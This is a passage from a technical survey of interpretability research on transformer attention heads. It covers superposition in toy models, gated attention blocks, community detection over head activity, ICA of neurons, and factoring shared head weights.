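| "keep" earlier, now "at" | $+\beta$ for "bay" | 0 | $+\beta$ for "bay" |
| No "keep", now "in" | $+\beta$ for "mind" | $-\beta$ for "mind" | 0 |
| No "keep", now "at" | $+\beta$ for "bay" | $-\beta$ for "bay" | 0 |

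If $\beta$ is large, the model gives the right token a probability close to 1 in the first two cases. In the other two, it gives all tokens equal probability, which is correct because the next token is random. Adding a third skip-trigram requires another entry in each OV circuit but not a third head.

Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description. A commenter on a follow-up post, Greenspan and Wynroe's *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (2023), argued that researchers first inferred superposition because they had not yet understood the algorithm. The layer can do the whole task with two operations, predicting from the current token and canceling the prediction unless "keep" is present, so two heads can split the work without superposition. The original inference assumed instead that each skip-trigram was a separate computation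 that needed its own head. The commenter attributed this mistake to thinking of a one-layer transformer as a collection of skip-trigrams.

The first of two possible replies is that trained models are less tidy than this solution. Anthropic found that trained heads divide the skip-trigrams between them. For instance, one head could predict "mind" after "in" and cancel "bay" after "at", while the other did the reverse. That would make each head harder to interpret, but the layer would still only predict and cancel, so this reply is not enough to defend the original claim.

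The second reply is stronger. The copying head needs one dimension per skip-trigram to raise each word's logit independently. A one-dimensional head can only write along a single line, so it can single out at most two words, one in each direction. Mathwin and colleagues set the weights of such a model by hand so that its two one-dimensional heads handle three skip-trigrams by the overlapping scheme. Skip-trigrams can therefore be in superposition when heads are small enough. The objection still holds against the argument from counting, because having more skip-trigrams than heads doesn't show that the model overlaps them.

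The two-head solution is also a useful test case for methods in this field. Removing the negative copying head has no effect on any text that contains "keep", which includes every text where a skip-trigram applies. A researcher who ablated the head only on those texts would conclude that it does nothing. On texts without "keep", the same ablation would make the model predict "mind" after every "in".

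A table of output lengths would also be misleading. Its columns would be (1,0) when "keep" is present and (1,1) when it is absent, up to scale. NMF could fit these columns exactly with one component per head, or with one component for the copying head and another for both heads together. Neither solution has a component for "keep … in → mind", because the two skip-trigrams produce identical columns.

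### Two heads with opposite preferences

Greenspan and Wynroe knew about the two-head solution and looked for another way to produce superposition. In their task, the current token is always the same, and the right answer depends on two earlier tokens. The tokens are the numbers 0 to 11. A meaningful sequence ends in 0 and contains exactly two tokens from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice. Order doesn't matter, so there are ten possible pairs, each with its own correct answer. The remaining sequences are noise.

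A one-layer model with two heads of five dimensions learned the task perfectly. Each head ranks the four important tokens and attends almost entirely to the highest-ranked one present. The first head's order is 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second head's is the reverse, so together they always attend to both tokens.

The rankings also carry information about tokens that a head doesn't attend to. Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4:

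- The first head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if 2 were present, so the pair must be 3 with 3, 4 or 1. The head promotes the answers for those three pairs.
- The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1. It promotes the answers for 4 with 4, 3 or 2.
- Only the pair of 3 and 4 is on both lists, so its answer gets the highest total.

The same reasoning singles out the right answer for all ten pairs. Greenspan and Wynroe describe the heads as implementing nested conditions and call the result computation in superposition. Factoring OV circuits separately from QK circuits can miss part of how such a model works. Here, the second head's OV circuit promotes three of the four pairs that contain 4, and the head's QK circuit explains why it leaves out the fourth.

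The commenter also objected to the word "superposition" here, because a single head can do the task. The head attends equally to the two important tokens. Each token adds 3 points to the answer for its pair with itself and 2 points to the answers for its other pairs. When tokens 3 and 4 are present, the correct answer gets 4 points, the answers for (3, 3) and (4, 4) get 3 each, and no other answer gets more than 2. When token 3 appears twice, the correct answer gets 6 points and the next-highest answers get 4. Ten pairs therefore fit into one head, provided it has at least four dimensions. Greenspan and Wynroe had noted in the post that one such head is enough.

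In reply, one of the post's authors largely accepted the criticism and agreed that overlapping, distributed heads are not enough for true superposition. But two one-dimensional heads also solved the task, and the one-head solution is unavailable at that size. The author added that models with two larger heads still learned the nested conditions, although a simpler solution existed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can distribute a behavior across heads even when this is unnecessary. It is weaker evidence for superposition, except perhaps in the smallest models, whose attention patterns Greenspan and Wynroe found much harder to interpret.

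### Five known units in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) built the true units into the data so that they were known in advance. The researchers generated five attention units, each with a fixed random OV matrix $W^r$. For every sample, they drew random token vectors $x_j$ and a random attention pattern $A^r$ for each unit. The patterns and OV matrices were sparse (mostly zero). The target was the sum of the five units' outputs, with negative values set to zero.

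The model has to reproduce this target with two heads. It receives the five attention patterns and learns a matrix $M$ with two rows and five columns, which mixes both the patterns and the OV matrices:

$$\hat A^k = \sum_{r=1}^{5} M_{kr} A^r, \qquad \hat W^k = \sum_{r=1}^{5} M_{kr} W^r$$

Writing $m_r$ for column $r$ of $M$, we can multiply out the two heads' combined output at token $i$, before the model sets negative values to zero:

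$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_j \hat A^k_{ij}\, \hat W^k x_j \;=\; \sum_{r=1}^{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} (m_r \cdot m_s) \sum_j A^r_{ij}\, W^s x_j$$

The target contains only the terms with $r = s$, each with weight 1. The other terms are interference, in which one unit's attention pattern moves information through another unit's OV matrix. They would all vanish if the five columns were perpendicular to each other, but a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If the columns were unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, for example, neighboring columns would interfere with weight 0.31 and non-neighboring columns with weight −0.81.

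Sparsity makes the interference tolerable because most of the interference terms are zero in any given sample, and setting negative values to zero removes some of the rest. Anthropic plotted the five columns and found a regular-looking arrangement, much like those that features had formed in its earlier toy models of neurons. The researchers saw little sign of superposition when the OV matrices were dense.

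The copying-head objection doesn't apply here because training can adjust only the ten numbers in $M$, so the model can't learn a cleverer algorithm. But this restricted design also limits how far the result applies to transformers. The model has no QK circuit or softmax, and it can mix attention patterns with negative weights. The result shows that sharing heads can help when the units are sparse, but not that ordinary training leads to such sharing.

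The formula also implies that the two heads have no individual meaning in this model. The output depends only on the dot products between columns, so rotating all five columns together would change both heads but not the output. Jermyn and colleagues later mixed attention patterns the same way in multitoken transcoders, sparse models they trained to imitate real attention layers.

### Gated Attention Blocks

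If the true units are spread over several heads, a method should be able to separate them again. Mathwin and colleagues tried this on OV-incoherent skip-trigrams by training a replacement layer with twice as many heads as the original. Each new head $h$ has a *gate* for every pair of positions, which multiplies the attention from position $i$ to position $j$:

$$g^h_{ij} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; a^h_i\, b^h_j)\big)$$

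The head computes the numbers $a^h_i$ and $b^h_j$ from the residual stream at the two positions. A gate of 0 blocks the connection and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged. The training objective is

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \alpha \sum_{i,j} \Big(\sum_h \big(g^h_{ij}\big)^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}$$

The first term makes the new layer's output match the original's. The second discourages several heads from using the same connection. One fully open gate adds a penalty of 1, while two half-open gates add 1.59, so the penalty is lower when each connection is given to one head. The researchers also fixed the scale of the value and output weights so that the layer couldn't shrink its gates and enlarge its other weights to compensate.

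Each experiment used 100,000 generated sequences of 11 tokens. Three original models, trained by gradient descent, had two heads for three skip-trigrams, three heads for four, and four heads for five. A skip-trigram counted as belonging to a head if the model still ranked the right token first when any combination of the other heads was removed. In the four-head model, four skip-trigrams each belonged to a single head and the fifth depended on all four heads. In the eight-head replacement model, every skip-trigram belonged to a single head. The method also worked on the two smaller models and on models with hand-set weights.

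There are several kinds of overlap that it can't separate:

- **Different source tokens.** The penalty compares heads only when they attend between the same two positions. In Greenspan and Wynroe's model the two heads usually attend to different tokens, so the penalty may not affect them.
- **Different layers.** The penalty covers one layer at a time, so it doesn't discourage a behavior from being shared between a head in one layer and a head in the next.
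- **Information too large for one head.** A commenter on the post imagined three behaviors that each need two heads' worth of dimensions. Three heads can handle them as the pairs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 1. Six heads in three separate pairs would be easier to interpret, but the penalty is the same because each behavior opens two gates either way.

Mathwin and colleagues also note that they did not systematically compare their layer with an ordinary one that had the same number of heads, or with a gated one trained without the penalty. It is therefore unclear how much of the separation comes from the gates and how much from having enough heads.

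In the copying-head solution, both heads attend from the current token to itself in texts without "keep", and the penalty discourages this kind of overlap. If the original layer used this algorithm, the replacement would probably compute the same outputs in another way. Mathwin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study in depth whether the two layers work alike, and they did not work out the mechanism in their trained originals. Their criterion wouldn't detect the difference either, because the copying head still ranks the right word first for every skip-trigram when the negative copying head is removed. Every skip-trigram would therefore count as belonging to the copying head, even though that head never checks for "keep".

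### The designer's units and the model's

Researchers can score a decomposition method against a known answer, but in most of these experiments they know only the task, not the algorithm the model learned. A method can therefore recover the behaviors the designer listed but miss the units the model uses.

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) reduced indirect object identification to six names and 60 possible sequences, and trained one-layer models only on those sequences. A model with one head narrowed the answer to the two names in the prompt but could not choose between them. A model with two heads was always right. In the two-head model, the first head's output lies mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the second head's lies mostly along the right name's direction minus the wrong one's, so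 adding the outputs cancels the wrong name. The second head's output also has a component along the sum.

Someone who used GPT-2 Small's 26-head circuit as the answer key for the two-head model would reject a correct decomposition. In the three-head table, SVD was wrong to return the sum and difference of two motifs, but in Adhikari's model the heads write something close to the sum and difference, so a method that returned one component per name would not match what they write.

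Whether a model is in superposition can depend on the same choice of units. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one attention layer to fit a linear relationship from 40 examples in the prompt. The trained layers used a positive and a negative head. The positive head averages the examples' answers, giving more weight to examples similar to the new input, and the negative head subtracts an average that gives more weight to dissimilar ones. With two tasks and four heads, each task got its own pair. With three heads, one head was positive for the first task and negative for the second, and the layer still handled both tasks. The three heads are not in superposition if the units are tasks, since there are only two, but they are if the units are positive and negative roles, since there are four. He, Pan and colleagues describe the three-head case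 as superposition.

The same issue comes up at a larger scale in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), where a model had to learn 12,800 skip-trigrams with eight heads of eight dimensions each. The researchers suspect superposition, mainly because of preliminary evidence about how the heads' imperfect attention patterns interact. That is better evidence than the ratio of skip-trigrams to heads, which proves little if a pair of heads can handle many skip-trigrams.

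Researchers have made a similar correction outside attention. One toy model seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

Researchers can check a decomposition better if they know the model's mechanism as well as its task. They can set the weights by hand, as in some of the models that Mathwin and colleagues tested, or train the model on a task that few mechanisms can solve. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) tests parameter decomposition on a two-layer model that can only succeed at its task by forming an induction head.

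When a task allows several solutions, the right answer can differ from one trained model to the next. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of tasks in which a model must find and reuse patterns from its context. It proves that an attention-only model that starts in a certain small subspace of possible weights stays there throughout training. Each coordinate of that subspace describes one elementary action of one part of the model, such as matching identical tokens or looking one position back. In a simplified setting where several circuits could solve the task, the random starting weights determined which one the model learned. Researchers can also use the coordinates to detect which circuits a trained model contains, so they can get the right answer from the individual model and not only from the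 task.

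## Grouping heads by correlated activity

Toy models have known behaviors but only a few heads. For a full-sized language model, the simplest approach is to record how active every head is on ordinary text and group the heads that are active on the same tokens. A researcher can do this without choosing a task first. However, this method only measures correlation, so heads in the same group may not work together.

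*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) uses an early version of this grouping to compare the heads of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It measures how differently the heads distribute their attention and places similar heads close together on a map. The map shows several clear clusters, many of which match behaviors the researchers had already described. Heads in the same layer also tend to lie close together. Later studies found the same tendency, which is the main obstacle to interpreting their groups.

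### From output lengths to communities

Li and colleagues took their procedure from neuroscience, where researchers correlate the activity of brain regions to find networks. They borrow the statistics and make no claim that transformers resemble brains. The procedure has five steps:

1. At each token $t$, measure the length $x_i(t)$ of the vector that head $i$ adds to the residual stream.
2. Correlate these lengths across tokens for every pair of heads.
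3. Repeat the calculation after regressing out the length of the residual stream, $r(t)$, from every head's activity. This corrected version is the main measure.
4. Set negative correlations to zero and divide the heads into *communities* with the Louvain algorithm, which merges heads step by step for as long as a score called modularity rises.
5. Compare the results with those from shuffled data.

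Modularity is high when heads correlate more within their communities than their overall level of correlation would predict:

$$Q(\gamma) = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(W_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the correlation between heads $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the sum of head $i$'s correlations, and $2m$ is the sum of $k_i$ over all heads. The last factor is 1 if the two heads are in the same community and 0 otherwise. A larger $\gamma$ favors smaller communities. Li and colleagues tried 16 values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 2 and kept the grouping with the largest $Q(\gamma)$. But for any fixed grouping, raising $\gamma$ can only lower $Q$, so their rule, taken literally, will almost always choose the smallest $\gamma$ and produce a few large communities.

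### Two tests against known groups

Llama-3.1-8B is a convenient test because its architecture already groups the heads into sets of four. The heads in each set share key and value weights, but each head has its own query and output weights. Before collecting data, Li and colleagues predicted that activity would reflect these sets. Within a layer, the average size of the correlation was 0.360 for pairs of heads in the same set and 0.176 for pairs in different sets.

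Heads in the same set also tended to fall in the same community. On average, 79.5% of a set's heads (3.2 out of four) shared a community, compared with 68.5% (2.7 out of four) when the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer. None of 10,000 shuffles reached 79.5%. The chance level is high because the communities are large. If a layer's 32 heads were split evenly between two communities, a random set of four would average 67.5%.

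The effect is real, but four heads that share keys and values receive much of the same information by design. The test therefore shows that the method detects shared architecture, not that the four heads carry out a behavior together.

The second test is more relevant to shared components. Li and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100,000 tokens of general text and checked whether the communities matched the seven roles in the IOI circuit. They measured *purity*, the share of the circuit's 26 heads that fall in the main community for their role, and *normalized mutual information*, which also accounts for how well the communities separate different roles. The second score is more informative because putting every head in one community would give a perfect purity of 1 but a normalized mutual information of 0.

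| | Mutual information | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, uncorrected correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Trained model, corrected correlations | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Trained model, role labels shuffled | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Model with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The contrast between 0.37 and 0.05 makes the result look stronger than it is. Chance agreement depends on the number and size of the communities, and the random model has hardly any community structure (its modularity is 0.008, against 0.176 for the trained model). Shuffling the labels keeps the trained model's communities, so 0.17 is the fairer baseline. The trained model still scores clearly higher, with $p$-values between 0.0003 and 0.006.

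Depth is a more serious problem, because the roles occupy different layers. Counting from layer 0, Wang and colleagues found the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3, the previous-token heads in 2 and 4, the induction heads in 5 and 6, the S-inhibition heads in 7 and 8, and the name movers, including negative and backup ones, in 9 to 11. Simply dividing the 12 layers into three blocks of four, without using activity, gives groups that match the roles better than the communities do, with a mutual information of 0.57 and a purity of 0.88. Communities that roughly followed depth could therefore have produced the published scores without reflecting the roles.

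Shuffling labels only among heads at similar depths would be a stricter test. The result would depend largely on whether the grouping separates the regular, negative and backup name movers, which are all in the last three layers.

### The common-input problem

All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so they can rise and fall together simply because they respond to the same thing. Suppose two heads never affect each other, but the activity of each has a correlation of 0.8 with the length of the stream. If they have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Regressing out the stream's length gives the *partial correlation*:

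$$\rho_{12\cdot r} = \frac{\rho_{12} - \rho_{1r}\,\rho_{2r}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{1r}^2)(1-\rho_{2r}^2)}}$$

In this example the partial correlation is zero, as it should be. Now suppose that both heads are also more active at the start of a word, which raises their correlation to 0.8. The partial correlation is then 0.44, although the heads still don't interact.

The correction used by Li and colleagues can remove only what the residual stream's length captures, and that length is a single number per token, while the stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The length is also an indirect measure of what the heads receive, because these models rescale the stream before each attention layer. Correlations within layers remained strong after the correction in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Li and colleagues attribute this to the shared stream and acknowledge that their method can't distinguish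 direct interaction from a common influence.

The permutation tests don't solve the problem either. One test scrambles the timing of each head's activity separately, which destroys every relationship between heads, including those due to common input. A result that beats this control shows that the heads are correlated, but not why.

If heads correlate because one passes information to another, pairs with a strong path between them should correlate more. Li and colleagues measured the strength of this path by the alignment between the two heads' weights. Across all pairs of an earlier and a later head, this alignment had almost no relationship with the correlation in activity (−0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B). The relationship was stronger in parts of the models, reaching 0.40 in the first third of Pythia-160M's layers. Direct communication between heads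 thus explains little of the overall pattern, although this measure does not capture paths through MLP layers.

The similarity between heads depends on what the model learns as well as on their shared input. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well a linear formula predicts one head's key vectors from another's. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median $R^2$ for a pair of heads is 0.57, and the average is 0.76 when the five best predictors are used together. With random weights, the average for a pair is below 0.05, even though those heads also read a common stream.

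Training could produce this similarity in two ways. Heads may learn to read the same directions, or the residual stream may come to vary in so few directions that heads reading different ones still get related information. In OLMo-2, an open model with published training checkpoints, the key weights within a layer overlapped increasingly during training, which is evidence for the first explanation. The value weights barely overlapped, but a head's value vectors could also be partly predicted from other heads, which suggests that the second contributes too. Applying random key weights to a trained model's residual stream would help separate the two effects.

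The OLMo-2 checkpoints also show why an untrained model is a poor control for common input. At the start of training, a head's best predictor was almost always in another layer, and only later did heads in the same layer become the best predictors. Because an untrained model lacks this grouping by layer, comparing it with a trained model can't show how much of the trained model's grouping is due to depth.

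Heads that predict each other well are not interchangeable. When the researchers stored only some heads' keys and values and reconstructed the others from them, halving the memory needed, average scores across five benchmarks fell by 9.9 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5 for Falcon3-10B. The linear formula therefore missed some information the models needed.

### One community per head, or several components

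Another limitation of community detection is that it puts each head in exactly one group. The line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku also attends within split words and numbers, but community detection can't assign it to two groups. ICA and NMF can, because a head may have a large loading on several components.

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) group MLP neurons rather than attention heads. They deliberately assign each neuron and each text sample to only one module, then move neurons and samples between modules to maximize the average activity within modules multiplied by a score that rewards balanced sizes. They describe this exclusivity as a simplification and propose looking for further memberships afterwards. Because the method doesn't allow modules to overlap, the lack of overlap isn't evidence that the model itself keeps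 its functions separate.

A less drastic option is to keep the communities and measure how far each head's connections extend beyond its own. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, compared the query vectors of every pair of heads across a set of questions, connected the most similar pairs and ran the Louvain algorithm. They then gave each head a *bridge score*:

$$\text{Bridge}_i = 1 - \sum_{k} \Big(\frac{s_{ik}}{s_i}\Big)^2$$

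Here $s_{ik}$ is the total strength of head $i$'s connections to community $k$, and $s_i$ is its total over all communities. The bridge score is 0 for a head connected to only one community and 0.5 for a head connected equally to two. In Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers ranked heads by how much a small change in each head's output would affect the loss. In the top quarter, 89% of heads had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 37% of the rest. The heads with the most effect on the loss thus tended to concentrate their connections in few communities.

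Huang and colleagues then removed weights from six models while sparing heads with low bridge scores and strong connections inside their own community. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was up to 20% lower than with other ways of distributing the cuts, so the scores are useful for pruning. But the scores also determined how much to cut from each layer as a whole, including its MLP, so some of the benefit may come from sparing the right layers. The communities are also vulnerable to the common-input problem, because every head in a layer computes its queries from the same stream.

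In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to factoring a table of tokens and heads into overlapping components. Each entry in their table is what they call a *susceptibility*, rather than an activity level. To measure it, they sample many slightly altered copies of a trained model in which only one head's weights differ, and record how the loss on a particular token varies with the loss on text in general. If changes that make the model worse overall also make this token harder to predict, the head probably helps to predict it. A susceptibility can be positive or negative, so it can distinguish a head that promotes a continuation from one that opposes it.

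The researchers applied PCA to such tables for a model with two attention layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. All heads had similar loadings on it, and it mostly separated the ends of words from their beginnings. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the model's known induction circuit from the other 11. The same separation appeared in all four models they trained from different random starting points.

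This is good evidence that a factorization can recover a known circuit without prior information about it. It also shows how small the relevant signal can be compared with a response that all heads share. Grouping by raw correlation would probably have put all of these heads in one group.

The signs of the second component's loadings are harder to interpret because PCA requires its components to be orthogonal. If the first component has nearly equal loadings on all heads, the second must have both positive and negative ones, just as SVD returned (1,1,1) and (1,0,−1) for the three-head table. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit promotes repeated sequences while the other heads suppress them, but *Patterning* (2026) reports that the unstandardized susceptibilities to induction patterns were positive for all heads and differed only in size.

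*Patterning* cleanly separated the induction circuit only after rescaling each head's column to the same mean and spread. Without rescaling, the second component mainly separated first-layer heads from second-layer heads, so differences in depth again obscured differences in function. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes these methods as established only for very small language models.

### ICA studies of neurons

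No published study appears to have applied ICA or NMF to a table of head activity for a whole language model. Ecco, a software library for inspecting transformers, includes an NMF tool, but it factors the activations of MLP neurons. Liu and colleagues also analyzed only MLP layers, using ICA, and left attention to future work. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in the vectors that these layers output. The ICA templates they found recurred in GPT-2 but often not in a larger model.

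Their masking experiments show what such components can and can't establish. They extracted ten components, or "functional networks", and kept only the neurons with large loadings on each. They then set those neurons to zero in a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to classify news articles:

| What they masked, out of 9,216 neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% |
| Network 1 (37 neurons) | 85.4% |
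| Network 2 (21 neurons) | 66.4% |
| Network 5 (36 neurons) | 57.5% |
| All ten networks (under 2% of neurons) | 55.6% |
| A random 15% of neurons | 84.9% |

Some of these small sets clearly matter far more than random ones. The reverse experiment supports this. With 512 components, the model kept its full accuracy when the researchers retained 1,606 neurons (17%) and masked the rest.

However, random neurons are a poorly matched control. Without prior rescaling, ICA gives larger loadings to neurons whose output varies more, so a fixed threshold tends to select neurons with large outputs. Zeroing these might do great damage even if they don't form a network. A better control would mask equally active neurons from several different networks.

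The damage in larger models was also too general to identify a function. Removing a component that carried out one specific behavior should impair that behavior and leave others mostly intact. After masking, Qwen2.5-3B scored zero on five of seven tasks and below 2% on the other two. Several of the tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored much higher, which means the model had stopped producing usable answers.

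*Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) rescaled each neuron and ran ICA separately on each layer's MLP neurons. It protected neurons with large loadings and pruned 20% of the model. For Vicuna-7B, perplexity rose from 11.3 to 16.4. FLAP, which scores neurons by how much they fluctuate, without using networks, reached 16.7 under the same conditions. ICA's advantage is so small that most of its success may come from finding important neurons rather than grouping them correctly.

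The third study, *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), uses ICA to detect whether one model derives from another. It extracts 64 components from each model's block outputs, which combine what attention and MLP layers have written to the residual stream. It runs both models on the same text and correlates the activity of each component in one model with that of each component in the other. The score uses only the highest of these 4,096 correlations, which was 0.95 for LLaMA-2-7B and its chat version. A high score is therefore evidence that related models share at least one pattern of activity, not that they share most of their components. The components also can't be attributed to particular heads, because the residual stream already adds the heads' outputs together.

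### Mining recurring attention patterns

An attention pattern contains more information than the length of a head's output because it records which tokens the head reads. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated each pattern as an image. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on Java files cut to 256 tokens. They trained a vision model on 72 million patterns to fill in the hidden half of each image. The vision model learned to do this only after they put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, because a few tokens receive most of the attention.

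The trained vision model condenses each pattern into 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues used these to cluster the patterns that each head produced on 11 kinds of input. Some clusters had the diagonal lines typical of induction heads, and others had vertical lines where a head attended to particular tokens throughout. They also found nested squares, which they believe no one had documented before. As a control, they fed the models random tokens. The squares disappeared, but one diagonal pattern still looked much like a cluster from real code.

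The researchers clustered each head separately because a joint analysis of up to 211 million patterns would have required too much computation. Cluster 3 in one head therefore has no connection to cluster 3 in another, and the method gives each head its own set of clusters without identifying shared components. Only the next step combines the heads, using a classifier to predict from every head's current cluster whether the model's answer is right. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored between 55% and 70%, depending on the task.

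Katzy and colleagues then zeroed the heads that mattered most to the classifier. They tested each task on 1,000 inputs the model had originally gotten right and 1,000 it had gotten wrong. Zeroing a small number of heads produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers, or 13.6% of the 2,000 inputs. This figure wouldn't carry over to ordinary use, which has a different mix of right and wrong answers. Gains occurred whether the zeroed heads' patterns had pointed to a correct answer or a wrong one, so a head's association with success didn't predict the effect of removing it.

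Zeroing more heads eventually made every originally correct answer wrong. In the 3B model, this happened on one task after the researchers zeroed 200 of the 720 heads, all associated with wrong answers. Zeroing random heads lowered accuracy gradually. The researchers suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer. Zeroing a few heads would then settle the competition, while zeroing many would destroy the last working circuit, but they say this needs more research. Because they ranked the heads individually, the results don't show which heads belong to the same circuit.

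## Factoring the weights of many heads

Some researchers look for shared components in a model's weights because the weights are the same for every text. They either compress the weight matrices of many heads into fewer parts or compare the directions in which heads read from and write to the residual stream. Correlations between heads, in contrast, depend on the text a researcher chooses, and they can't distinguish heads that work together from heads that respond to the same input.

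### Query and key dimensions that all heads share

A head scores an earlier token against the current one along pairs of directions. It reads the current token along a query direction $q_r$ and the earlier token along the matching key direction $k_r$, then multiplies the two numbers. BERT-base has 12 heads of 64 dimensions in each layer, so a layer has 768 such pairs, each of which belongs to one head. In the collaborative attention of Cordonnier and colleagues, all heads in a layer use one common list of $R$ pairs, and head $h$ has a *mixing vector* $m_h$ that weights them:

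$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} m_{hr}\,(q_r \cdot x_i)(k_r \cdot x_j)$$

Ordinary attention is the special case in which $m_{hr}$ is 1 for the head's own 64 pairs and 0 for all others. The formula also implies that

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{r=1}^{R} m_{hr}\, q_r k_r^\top$$

This form is a CP decomposition of the layer's stacked QK circuits, with the mixing weights as the head loadings. A researcher can therefore convert a trained layer to it without running the model on any text. In BERT-base, the conversion is exact with 768 pairs and approximate with fewer.

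By Kruskal's theorem, an exact factorization is unique if the query directions are linearly independent, the key directions are linearly independent, and no two query-key pairs have proportional loadings across the heads. Ordinary heads fail the last condition because all 64 pairs in a head have the same loadings, so they can be mixed freely without changing the head's weights.

Cordonnier and colleagues first checked whether trained heads overlap. Individual heads in BERT-base used most of their 64 dimensions. But when they multiplied a layer's full query and key matrices, which amounts to adding up its 12 QK circuits, about a third of the product's dimensions captured almost all of the variance. They concluded that the heads use the same subspaces.

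However, adding the circuits exaggerates the overlap. Suppose each of 12 heads uses two directions equally strongly, one shared by all the heads and one of its own. In the sum, the shared direction is 12 times as strong as each private one. Variance grows with the square of strength, so the shared direction accounts for 144 of the 156 units of variance in the sum, or 92%, but only half in each head.

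Compression is a better test. On English-to-German translation, a model trained from scratch with 512 ordinary query and key dimensions per layer scored 27.40 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. A collaborative model matched that score with 128 dimensions. But an ordinary model with 128 dimensions scored 26.89, so most of the dimensions were barely needed even without sharing, and sharing raised the score by about half a point.

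Models trained the ordinary way were harder to compress. BERT-base kept its performance on the three language tasks tested when the researchers cut the dimensions from 768 to 512 without further training. At 256, its average score on a set of language tasks fell from 83.0 to 81.7 even after retraining, and at 128 it fell to 77.6. ALBERT, a BERT variant that reuses one layer's weights at every depth, lost 2.2 points at 512. Cordonnier and colleagues suspect that this reuse forces the heads to use more varied directions.

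Heads can share dimensions and still behave differently. Suppose one pair of directions responds to names and another to words that have occurred before. A head with mixing weights (1, 1) will attend to repeated names, while a head with weights (1, −1) will attend more to names that have occurred only once. A factorization that compresses both heads perfectly would find only the information they have in common, even though they use it for opposite purposes.

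### Shared factors within a layer

Collaborative attention covers only queries and keys. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *TensorLLM*, factor all four of a head's weight matrices together. They stack the matrices into a three-sided array and apply a Tucker decomposition in which the heads of a layer share their factors:

$$w^h_{abc} \approx \sum_{p,q,t} g^h_{pqt}\; u_{ap}\, v_{bq}\, z_{ct}$$

Here $a$ runs over the dimensions of the residual stream, $b$ over the head's internal dimensions, and $c$ over the four matrices. All heads in the layer share the factors $u$, $v$ and $z$, so the small core $g^h$ must contain everything that distinguishes head $h$ from the others.

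Gu and colleagues compressed one layer at a time, without retraining, and tested the models on four question-answering datasets. These are their results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Compression of the layer's attention weights | Accuracy before and after | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 247 times | 19.6%, 20.2% | 3.40, 4.49 |
| FEVER | 15 times | 50.2%, 58.9% | 1.24, 1.02 |
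| Bios Profession | 75 times | 75.6%, 81.2% | 4.64, 4.57 |
| WikidataQA | 47 times | 51.8%, 68.8% | 3.52, 2.63 |

Gu and colleagues attribute the gains to removing noise from the weights. The figure of 247 is less impressive than it looks. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the parameter count implies that the compressed layer can read and write fewer than 70 of them. A layer that can lose so much without affecting accuracy on one dataset may not matter much for that dataset. The model's loss also rose, so its predictions got worse in a way that accuracy didn't measure. On HotPotQA, where an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the generated text, Llama 2's loss tripled while its accuracy rose by two points.

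The best settings differed between datasets. If compression had found a subspace in which the heads really work, one setting should have suited most tasks.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of sharing between heads. Compressing each of the four matrix types separately worked less well, but this variant still compresses all the heads in a layer jointly, and so does the rival method it was compared with. A suitable control would give each head its own factors while keeping the total number of parameters the same. Another problem is that the factor $v$ describes directions inside a head, so rotating a head's queries and keys together changes how well $v$ fits but not what the head does. The factor $u$ doesn't have this problem because it describes directions in the residual stream.

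### Shared weights across layers

Zhussip, Shopkhoev and colleagues (2026), in *Share Your Attention*, share weights between layers. Their method, MASA, writes each layer's query matrix as a weighted sum of a few *atoms*, which are full-sized matrices common to all layers:

$$W_\ell = \sum_{s=1}^{S} c_{\ell s} D_s$$

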